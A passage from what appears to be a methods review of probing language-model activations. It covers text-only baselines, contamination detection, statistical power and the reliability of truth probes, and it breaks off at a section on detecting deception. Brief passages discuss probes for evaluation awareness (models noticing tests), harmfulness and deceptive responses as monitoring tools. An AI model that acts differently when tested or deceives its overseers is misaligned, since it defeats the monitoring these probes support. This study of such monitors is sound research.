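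This is good evidence that the probes use something the text classifiers miss. But the probes also rely on surface cues, since their score on all three questions fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test.

A stronger embedding model than E5 might close the gap. That would not rule out that Llama represents what a request requires, because the other model might compute the same thing. A baseline built on another language model tests whether the information is specific to the probed model, which is a stricter test than whether the probed model represents more than the words themselves.

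### Could neighbouring words explain it?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) raised a similar doubt about grammar in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. Researchers often give a probe the activation of a single word and assume that it can't predict how the word relates to others unless the model has already computed those relations. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that the activation may just contain information about the neighbouring words.

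Small nonlinear probes were trained to identify a nearby word, out of 8,282 possible words, from BERT's activation at one position. At the embedding layer, their accuracy was 6% to 12%. At the best later layers, it was 62% for the next word, 51% for the previous word, 24% for words two steps away and 15% for words three steps away.

The context-only hypothesis is that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. For example, a probe could learn that a noun between "the" and "barks" is usually a subject. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann, the usual baselines can't rule this out. Random word vectors and control tasks test memorisation, and the embedding layer contains no information about neighbouring words. Untrained networks mix in that information, but a probe may do better on a trained network just because the network preserves it in a more usable form.

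Restricting the probe does not answer this question either. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with up to 1,024 examples, probes for grammatical relations did better on BERT's embedding layer than on layer 6, which was the best layer when the probes had more data. If layer 6 represented grammar directly, its advantage over the embedding layer should have been largest with few examples. In ELMo, joining each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, made probes do better on the word vectors than on the first layer until they had about 2,000 examples. Comparisons on small datasets can therefore depend on the width of the input.

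The hypothesis that a probe reads the text instead of the model is hard to reject, partly because it is so broad. The words of a sentence largely determine its grammar, so a flexible enough probe could always work from the words alone. A narrower version can be tested by comparing a linear probe on the activation with a linear classifier on the concatenated vectors of the word and its neighbours. If the probe still does better with plenty of data, the model has probably combined the words in a way that a weighted sum cannot.

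### What the margin means

A positive margin means that the activations make the label easier to read, not that they add information. A margin of zero is harder to interpret. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, token count did better than two of the three probes, but all three still correlated with the number of propositions at 0.40 to 0.49 after controlling for length. The probes had picked up something besides length, and subtracting one score from the other would have hidden it.

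*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by fitting one probe to the baseline features alone and another to the baseline features and the activations together, then measuring how much the activations add. Suppose that text length and a signal in the activations each match a balanced yes-or-no label 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Either one alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the margin between them is zero. Together they leave 0.54 bits, so the activations add 0.18 bits. Accuracy would miss this gain, because the combined probe can only guess when the two signals disagree, and so is still right 80% of the time.

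The gain from adding activations also depends on the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and then changed the mix of studies. The gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still provided about 95% of the possible gain, so the drop isn't evidence of a worse representation.

### The search for contaminated benchmarks

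A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Researchers look for contamination using membership inference methods, which are meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training data. To evaluate these methods, they need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, and they have often separated the two by date.

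Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify which texts in eight published datasets a model had seen in training, without using the model. They beat the best reported method on all eight. In WikiMIA, the seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the unseen ones are about events from 2023 or later. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best published method identified 43.2% of the seen texts. Checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a word-count classifier identified 94.7%.

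A narrow gap in dates does not remove the problem. In one dataset comparing research papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to one conference. The blind method identified 2.7% of the seen papers at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly more than the published method's 2.5%.

Activation probes have the same weakness. Braun discusses a probe by Liu and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative. The same method scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where it could not use dates.

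Braun's *Excess Separability* protocol starts with a surface baseline that combines the average of the embedding layer, character n-grams, simple counts and the likelihood of the text under a different model. On WikiMIA this baseline was about 86% accurate, so the protocol yields no verdict. On texts from the Pile, a large training corpus, the baseline scored 49% to 52% at separating the training set from the held-out set.

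In simulations without contamination, Braun tried subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's. The false positive rate rose with the size of the baseline, from 3% with 96 features to 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The larger baselines were harder to fit with the same number of examples, so their accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

The final protocol instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. It gives each layer ℓ a weight w_ℓ, and the weights add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline at every layer has no effect. Surface differences may still be easier to read at some layers than at others. To estimate this, Braun splits a set of unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface and fits the same probes to tell them apart. Their accuracy P_ℓ serves as a placebo, because neither group was in the training data.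 The test statistic is

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

where A_ℓ is the accuracy of the real probe. A permutation test that refits the real probe then gives the p-value.

### A subtracted baseline is an estimate

Braun applied the protocol to models with 1.4 billion parameters that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by putting a random subset of the PIQA benchmark into the training data either 7 or 50 times. The surface baseline was about 51% accurate, as expected when the questions are chosen at random.

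| Copies in training data | Text shown to the model | p, placebo treated as exact | p, placebo's uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result was initially significant, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would only have raised its p-value to 0.03. But the result implied that 7 copies leave a clearer trace than 50, which was odd, and the statistic had the opposite sign when the model saw only the question.

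The permutation test had shuffled the labels but kept the placebo fixed, although the placebo came from one random split. Braun repeated the split eight times for each test. The standard deviation of the placebo correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores that made up the null distribution.

For the significant result, the ratio was 1.31. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times as large as before. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a score about 2.4 standard deviations above the null average. Dividing 2.4 by 1.65 gives about 1.5, or a p-value of roughly 0.07. Braun got 0.0745 by adding random noise of the right size to the shuffled scores.

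None of the four tests therefore shows contamination. The protocol can miss small effects, though, so the models may still have kept some trace of the questions.

The same arithmetic applies when a probe beats a text classifier by an ordinary margin. Suppose the team's probe scores 75% on its 71 held-out Spanish statements and a text classifier scores 65%. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 points. But the two usually make some of the same errors, so resampling the statements and recomputing both scores on each sample gives a better interval. Choo and colleagues do this for their main test set, and keep related requests together when they resample.

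### Removing the confound from the data

A baseline can only account for the text features that someone thought to include. Building the dataset so that the classes differ in fewer ways is often safer. The team could arrange its Spanish statements in sets of four:

- "gato" means "cat" (true), and "perro" means "dog" (true)
- "gato" means "dog" (false), and "perro" means "cat" (false)

Each word occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no weighted sum of word counts can separate the true statements from the false ones. All four statements have to be on the same side of the train-test split. The true statements would still be more predictable as text, so the team would also need to control for predictability, for example with negated statements like those Marks and Tegmark used.

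Published pairs are often less tightly matched. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) pairs 240 moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic, but one sentence can be up to 1.5 times as long as the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* matches its prompt pairs for style, length and topic, but a word-count classifier could still detect the references to a test.

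Probing datasets need to control for topic in the split as well as in the pairs. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, pairs questions on the same topic and keeps each cluster of topics in one split. Otherwise, a probe could get the grade right by telling a question about liver metastases from one about parking, without learning anything about the grading criteria.

Strict matching can also discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared reasoning problems with factual questions, and token count alone predicted the class very strongly. Pairing examples of nearly equal length left only 20 usable ones, so the study matched within broader length ranges instead.

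Another option is to vary the confound independently of the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* did this for probes meant to detect tests. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat classified 94.5% of chat requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout. A second probe, trained on both classes in both layouts, made this mistake on only 7.2%. It may still have learned the source of the texts, because all the chat requests came from one collection and all the test prompts from others. A text classifier trained on the same data would help check this.

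Random assignment is the strongest design where it is possible. Oren and colleagues could use it because they controlled what went into the training data. Researchers can also randomly choose which requests include a statement that the model is being tested, though they can't randomly assign whether a given sentence is true.

Changing how a dataset obtains its answers can also help. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of six datasets for detecting false answers put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. A simple measure of text similarity had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98 on these four and about 0.5 on the two datasets where models wrote their own answers. The best probes still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, one of those two, but none of the 22 methods significantly beat chance on the other. The similarity measure was not trained on the labels, so a text classifier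 trained on them might account for part of the 0.91.

Researchers can also test a probe on a dataset built differently. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes for false answers performed close to chance outside their training data. This alone does not prove that the probes relied on the wording, because errors in a summary may differ from errors in an answer to a question.

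A harmfulness probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gives a clearer case. It was 99.4% accurate on its own datasets, but on new ones it flagged 5.4% of harmless requests and only 0.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. A badly placed threshold cannot explain why it flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors.

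A new dataset may share textual cues with the training set, so a transfer test also needs a text baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trains its probes and text classifiers on the same 450 prompts and tests both on 2,474 prompts from other collections.

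## Which baselines does a probing study need, and how much data?

The baseline a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. They can make four different claims from the same probe score, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are decodable from the activations | A permutation test that repeats the whole pipeline | The wording alone may predict the labels |
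| This layer makes them easy to decode | Selectivity if the label belongs to a word or another recurring item, otherwise description length | They may be just as easy to decode from the text |
| Training put this there | The same probe on untrained networks | Training may only have kept the wording in a more readable form |
| The model computed this beyond the wording | The strongest text-only classifier, on the same splits | An untrained network might beat that classifier too |

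Passing one of these tests doesn't make up for skipping another, because a result can pass one and fail the other. Earlier sections give examples for most pairs. A probe can pass a permutation test on the "larger than" statements using only their wording, and an untrained LSTM beat a simple text baseline at spotting replaced words.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran several comparisons on one probe. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and trained probes to name the emotion. On the 800 held-out descriptions they got these accuracies:

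| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF–IDF) | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 above the word-count baseline. The 9-point gap is well outside the noise for 800 descriptions, so emotions are easier to read from the layer than from word counts. The study would also need an untrained network as a baseline to show that the difference comes from training, since random networks matched BERT on the sentiment of film reviews.

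### Planning a study with 200 test statements

Suppose a team wants to know whether Llama-3-8B's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. It collects 600 unrelated facts and writes one statement about each, half of them true. It uses 300 statements for training, 100 for choosing a layer and 200 for testing. If it adds rewordings later, they go in the same split as the original statement and don't count as new test items. The probe has 4,096 inputs, and the team can place it at any of 33 layers.

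Before running anything, the team should work out the study's power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a probe with true accuracy a, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new statements, and n test items, power is roughly

Φ( ((a − 0.5)√n − 0.5z) / √(a(1 − a)) )

where z is 1.645 for a single one-sided test at the 5% level and 2.965 after a Bonferroni correction for 33 layers. With 200 items, a probe at a layer fixed in advance has to score above 55.8%. A probe whose true accuracy is 60% does so 89% of the time. With the correction it has to score above 60.5%, which is more than its true accuracy, and its power falls to 44%. (Scores come in whole statements, so the exact thresholds are 113 and 122 correct answers, and power is slightly lower, at 86% and 41%.)

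| True accuracy | Test items | Power, layer fixed in advance | Power, Bonferroni over 33 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 200 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 400 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 55% | 200 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 55% | 400 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 55% | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The team would need about 430 test items to search all 33 layers on the test set with 89% power. Fixing the layer in advance therefore saves about 230 test statements, so using 100 statements for validation seems worthwhile. The layer chosen on validation data may be slightly worse than the best, but neighbouring layers tend to perform alike. The Bonferroni column also somewhat understates the power of the search, because it gives the chance of detecting one particular layer. If ten layers carry the signal, the chance that at least one passes is higher. The maximum statistic would also recover some of the lost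 power.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that low power also distorts the results that do pass. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would pass the corrected test about one time in twenty, and its passing scores would average about 62%. Readers who saw only the successful studies would think the signal was more than twice as far above chance as it is.

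Showing that a probe beats a text classifier takes more data than showing that it beats chance. Suppose the text classifier's true accuracy is 55% and the probe's is 60%. McNemar's test, the usual way to compare two classifiers on the same statements, uses only the statements that exactly one of them gets right. If those make up a quarter of all statements, testing on 200 statements gives a power of 0.41, and reaching 0.80 takes about 620. If the probe and the text classifier make their errors independently, reaching 0.80 takes about 1,200.

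The study could easily end with the probe getting 122 statements right and the text classifier 112, including 30 that only the probe got right and 20 that only the classifier did. The team could then say that truth is decodable from the activations, but not yet that the model adds anything to the wording, because a split of 30–20 or better for the probe happens about 10% of the time by chance.

### How many training examples?

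These calculations take the probe's true accuracy as given, but that accuracy depends on the amount of training data. As a simple model, suppose the activations of true and false statements form two round Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, far enough apart that the best possible linear probe would score 84%. A difference-of-means probe trained on 300 statements would have a true accuracy of about 60%, rising to 64% with 600 statements, about 73% with 2,400 and about 80% with 10,000.

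A probe's true accuracy can therefore be only 60% even when the activations contain a much stronger signal. In this model, 300 more training statements would raise the power of the Bonferroni test from 0.44 to 0.85, about as much as 200 more test statements would. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a good penalty can exploit that, so a team should measure its own learning curve by training on a quarter, a half and all of its data.

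Very large training sets cause the opposite problem, because a probe with enough examples can learn the task from almost any input that preserves the words. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the margin over untrained networks shrank as the number of labels grew. Researchers should therefore plot the probe and its baselines over the same range of training sizes. Bollepally and colleagues' probe improved from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320, but they report the word-count score only for the full training set, so we can't tell whether the margin grew or shrank.

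Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to develop a procedure for choosing dataset size. A team runs a small pilot study, measures the difference between the two setups it wants to compare, and uses half that difference in a bound from learning theory to calculate the training set size. Zhu and colleagues checked the results by simulation, repeatedly drawing test items and counting how often McNemar's test was significant.

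In the simulations, 1,024 test items were too few to show that BERT's activations predict a sentence's tense better than averaged GloVe word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. For one comparison between a linear and a nonlinear probe, even about 16,400 were too few. Zhu and colleagues call such comparisons "collapsed" and advise against trying to resolve them with more data. That is reasonable if the difference is too small to matter, but a nonsignificant result alone doesn't prove that there is no difference.

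The recommended training sizes are much less useful. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 were enough in the simulations. The bound also contains a counting error. If a probe has D + 1 weights and each can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)^(D+1) possible probes, but the paper uses 2³² × (D+1). With D = 4,096, the paper's count implies that about 40,000 examples guarantee an accuracy within 5 points of the best possible. The correct count gives about 73 million, which is useless for planning. The simulations are still worth copying because they don't depend on the bound.

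### Covering every kind of case

The number of examples matters less if they are all of one kind. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty tested them on fourteen separate datasets and fitted a curve to each set of results to find the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half the total improvement.

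The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. Most of the gap arose because instruction probes trained on one kind of conversation did less well on other kinds. Their AUROC on the other kinds was 0.80, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes probes. For example, an instruction probe that has learned to spot unjustified refusals still has to learn separately to spot a reply that contradicts its source. When Checkervarty trained probes only on conversations of the kind they would be tested on, the medians were 7 to 11 for all three concepts. On the log scale, coverage of the different kinds explains 79% of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts, and 66% when the training conversations are real.

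Checkervarty's rule of thumb for K kinds of case is to multiply the number of examples needed for one kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where T is the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If the team's statements cover six topics and T is 0.75, R is 3.5, so 10 examples for one kind become 35 for the whole set. This only gets the probe halfway to its plateau. On real conversations the formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 datasets, and on generated ones for 8 of 13. The study covers three concepts and uses one type of linear probe for monitoring, so the ranking is more likely to carry over to truth probes than the numbers are.

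More data of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When one generator received only a general description of instruction following, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

### What the baselines cost, and when to run them

A sensible order starts with the comparisons that could make the rest unnecessary:

1. Text-only classifiers. They don't need the model at all and usually take minutes. If one scores 99%, the team should rebuild the dataset before it saves a single activation.
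2. The power calculation, which takes a few lines of code. For paired comparisons Card and colleagues recommend simulation, with the rate of agreement estimated from validation data.
3. The permutation test. It reuses the saved activations, so the only cost is refitting the probes, and ridge regression makes that very fast.
4. Selectivity or description length, if the claim is about ease. A control task needs one more set of probes, and online coding needs one probe per block of labels.
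5. Untrained networks. Each one needs a new pass over all the texts, and a new set of probes.

A pass over 600 short statements takes seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, it would take roughly two to four hours per network on a data-centre GPU.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a valid test doesn't need many random networks. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is enough to test one layer, or the best of 33 layers if the team also takes the best layer of each random network. Testing each layer separately with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 659 random networks.

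All the baselines should use the same splits and scoring as the probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for shuffled labels, character sequences and random projections of the activations. It notes that a random projection keeps part of the original information, so it shows what compression loses and can't serve as a chance level.

### What to report

The most useful figure is the probe's margin over each baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports margins over the best of four text classifiers, and ranking the results by margin gives quite a different order from ranking them by raw accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe detected with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff, but text alone was enough to reach 95.2%, because nearly all such questions mention a year. The margin was 7.4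 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, and 2.4 points for predicting whether its answer would be correct, which is less than the standard deviation between folds.

An average margin can also hide cases where the probe adds nothing. In the emotion study, the activations beat word counts by 9 points at telling "sad" from "hopeful", but were a point worse at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

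Each margin needs an interval. The spread between cross-validation folds isn't a standard error, because the folds share most of their training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids this problem by training each probe once and resampling the 2,474 separate test prompts 1,000 times. The resulting interval leaves out the variation from training, so researchers should also refit the probe with several seeds and splits.

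The confabulation study refitted its probes on 30 balanced subsets of the questions and reported the lowest and highest margins between the probe's score and the text score. These subsets overlap, and their range is a poor guide to results on new questions. Two results for Llama 3.2 3B had ranges entirely above zero, but when the study resampled the questions, both intervals included zero. A permutation test showed that margins of about one point can arise without any signal. One reason is that the probe's score was the best of 29 layers, while the text score was the best of only four classifiers.

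Readers can judge this kind of bias only if they know everything the team tried, including layers, token positions, penalties, rewritten prompts, dropped datasets and earlier versions of the labels. If the team chose the layer on validation data and used the test set once, as Bollepally and colleagues did, it should say so.

### Reading a negative result

A probe may fail to beat its baseline because there was nothing to find or because the study was too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who tests whether a model represents gender. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but on a hundred sentences that seldom mention gender it is 0.55, indistinguishable from chance.

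The model could be exactly the same in both tests. Suppose it separates the genders perfectly whenever a sentence mentions one, and that sentences without a mention fall halfway between. If a share α of sentences mentions gender, the highest possible AUROC is

1 − (1 − α)²/2

At α = 5% this is 0.55. The auditor's result is therefore compatible with a perfect representation of gender, and Hai and Li say the auditor should conclude "underpowered", not "unbiased". A deception probe that treats every token of a response as an example could have the same problem, because many tokens in a deceptive response are ordinary words.

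A negative result is informative when the researchers say how large an effect they can rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by reporting the narrowest band around chance that its data support. For a score slightly above 50%, the band is the distance from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. If the team's probe scored 52% on 200 statements, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the band 7.8 points, so the team could say that the probe's true accuracy is probably below 58%. With 2,000 independent statements, the same score would put it below 54%. The method is just as useful for very large studies, where a trivial effect can be statistically significant.

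The sample size in this calculation has to be the number of independent items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a null result from a study that could detect effects as small as 0.335 standard deviations. But its 195 examples came from 75 prompts, and the paper acknowledges that this weakens the conclusion. If extra examples from the same prompt added no new information, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54 standard deviations.

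Even a precise null result applies only to the probe that produced it. According to Braun's summary, Belinkov's review treats a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen layer and token. A probe's true accuracy also depends on its training data, so the 58% limit applies to a probe trained on 300 statements. In the Gaussian model above, a probe trained on enough examples could reach about 80% accuracy on the same activations.

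## Which claims about what models know survive these comparisons?

Few of the well-known claims about what language models know were first published with a full set of baselines. Other researchers often ran the missing baselines later, on different models and data, so judging a claim usually means combining results from several papers.

### Whether a statement is true

Marks and Tegmark concluded in 2023 that large enough language models linearly represent the truth of simple statements. Their best evidence is that probes transfer well between topics. They trained probes on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. On the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, accuracy was above 95% for every kind of probe they used.

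The paper's main text reports no baselines using shuffled labels, an untrained network or a text-only classifier, but the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary compensates for much of this. A direction that sorted the number comparisons by chance would not be expected to sort Spanish vocabulary too. A word-count classifier trained on the number comparisons would also fail, because its training data doesn't contain words like "gato" or "cat".

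Truth probes that transfer to the Spanish statements may still be detecting predictability, because the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely nonfactual text also did well on those statements. The probes trained on nonfactual text tended to do worse than chance on datasets where false statements are more predictable than true ones. Marks reported in a comment on the post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) that truth probes on the 70-billion-parameter model often still worked on such datasets.

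The statements about cities have since come closest to passing every test. Garg's text classifier scored 46% on them, and Marks found that their truth was not linearly readable in a LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. On other statements, a permutation test that repeated the search over layers gave its smallest possible p-value. Probes for simple statements therefore seem to detect something that training produced and that the wording alone does not reveal, though it is harder to establish that this is truth.

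### What happens when a statement contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained small neural networks, rather than linear classifiers, as probes on statements about several topics, tested them on a topic they had left out, and kept the best of ten probes for each layer. They then tested probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

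| Test on scientific facts | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated statements, no negation in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated statements, after training on the ordinary versions and on 550 negated statements about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated statement the same answer as the original statement and score about 18%. These probes scored between 18% and what guessing would give. They did poorly even when their training included negated examples, so Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that merely correlates with truth.

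In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. One of them wrote in a comment on *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs* that negated statements separate along a different direction from ordinary ones, so a classifier trained on ordinary statements would not generalise to them.

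An XOR direction of the kind Marks studied would produce this pattern. If g is a general truth direction and p is a perpendicular direction for the XOR of truth and negation, ordinary statements separate along g + p and negated ones along g − p. A difference-of-means probe trained on ordinary statements transfers to negated ones if g is longer than p, and scores below 50% on them if p is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw signs of both cases in LLaMA-2-13B. The city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and in the same direction in later layers.

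Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels p and leaves g. This may be why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better after training on statements together with their opposites. It does not explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in late layers, where the two directions were aligned in LLaMA-2-13B.

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, built on the two-dimensional subspace, separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Probes' failures on negated statements therefore look more like a problem with their training data than a sign that models lack a general representation of truth.

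### Fifteen hundred truth probes

*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested transfer more broadly. It trained about 1,500 probes by combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, and scored each probe on every dataset. Each probe had 5,120 input dimensions and at most 400 training questions, so it could have fitted any labels.

The post measures "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best one, chosen on validation data, averaged 92.8%.

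These figures are less impressive than they look, because recovered accuracy is not adjusted for chance. On a yes-or-no dataset, coin tosses recover 53% when direct training reaches 95%, and 80% when it reaches only 62.5%. A commenter raised a similar worry, and the author replied that the thresholds had looked sensible but did not list them. Testing probes trained on shuffled labels on the same 18 datasets would show how many pass the 80% mark by luck.

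The post also uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers sound likely, to test whether probes measure only how likely the text is. Of the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% measured something beyond likelihood. The author was less sure that this dataset can separate what is true from what people think is true.

The main remaining dispute is whether probes detect truth or another property that fits the same labels. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, and Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that fit such labels about as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from these properties. The standard baselines can't either, since a model may well have learned in training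 which claims are common. Testing the difference requires statements that are true but widely disbelieved, or false but widely believed.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why models might develop such a direction. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model can better predict the next statement by tracking whether the previous one was false.

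They built a toy world with sequences of four tokens, such as a country, its capital, a person and that person's nationality. In a share ρ of the sequences both facts are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of sequence it is in saves, on predicting the second fact,

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

when there are many possible answers. This is one full bit when half of the sequences are false and only 0.08 bits when 1% are. Even at 1%, one-layer transformers came to separate true from false linearly. They first memorised the facts and developed the truth direction later.

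The network retrieves the answer it predicts for the subject and subtracts the answer in the input. When the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The layer's normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, true and false sequences in this model are not linearly separable at that position.

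The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text comes from news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But such labels usually record whether a text presents an event as having happened. Even when the sentence "The company did not raise prices" is true, the price rise would be labelled "false", so some of the clustering may come from articles that say many events did not happen.

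In the toy world, the true answer is the one that appears most often with its subject. A truth direction that arises this way would track what the training text usually says, one of the alternatives Levinstein and Herrmann listed.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

A probe that needed no labels could avoid the limits of what people know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It makes two copies of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two copies add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. For each question the loss is

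[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in this way, although the method assumes that few features other than truth are. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" copy probability 1 and the "No" copy 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

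The theorem shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that CCS will find them or that a linear probe can express them. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, though, a linear probe can come close to almost any such assignment, as Cover's count implies. In that case, what CCS finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the prompts for half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS had predicted the sentiment of the original reviews well. With the added words, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. Two standard clustering methods, principal component analysis and k-means, failed similarly.

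A more realistic version added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment the prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned Alice's answer on questions about companies.

Chance accuracy for CCS is above 50%, because the method doesn't identify which of its two groups is "true" and researchers pick whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy. With 100 questions, coin tosses scored this way average about 54%. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes reached 50% to 57% on LLaMA, which is little or no evidence that they detected truth. Most of them had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it.

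CCS therefore fails as a general way to find knowledge. It can still recover truth when truth is the most prominent difference between questions, but checking that it did requires labels.

### Whether a model is deceiving someone

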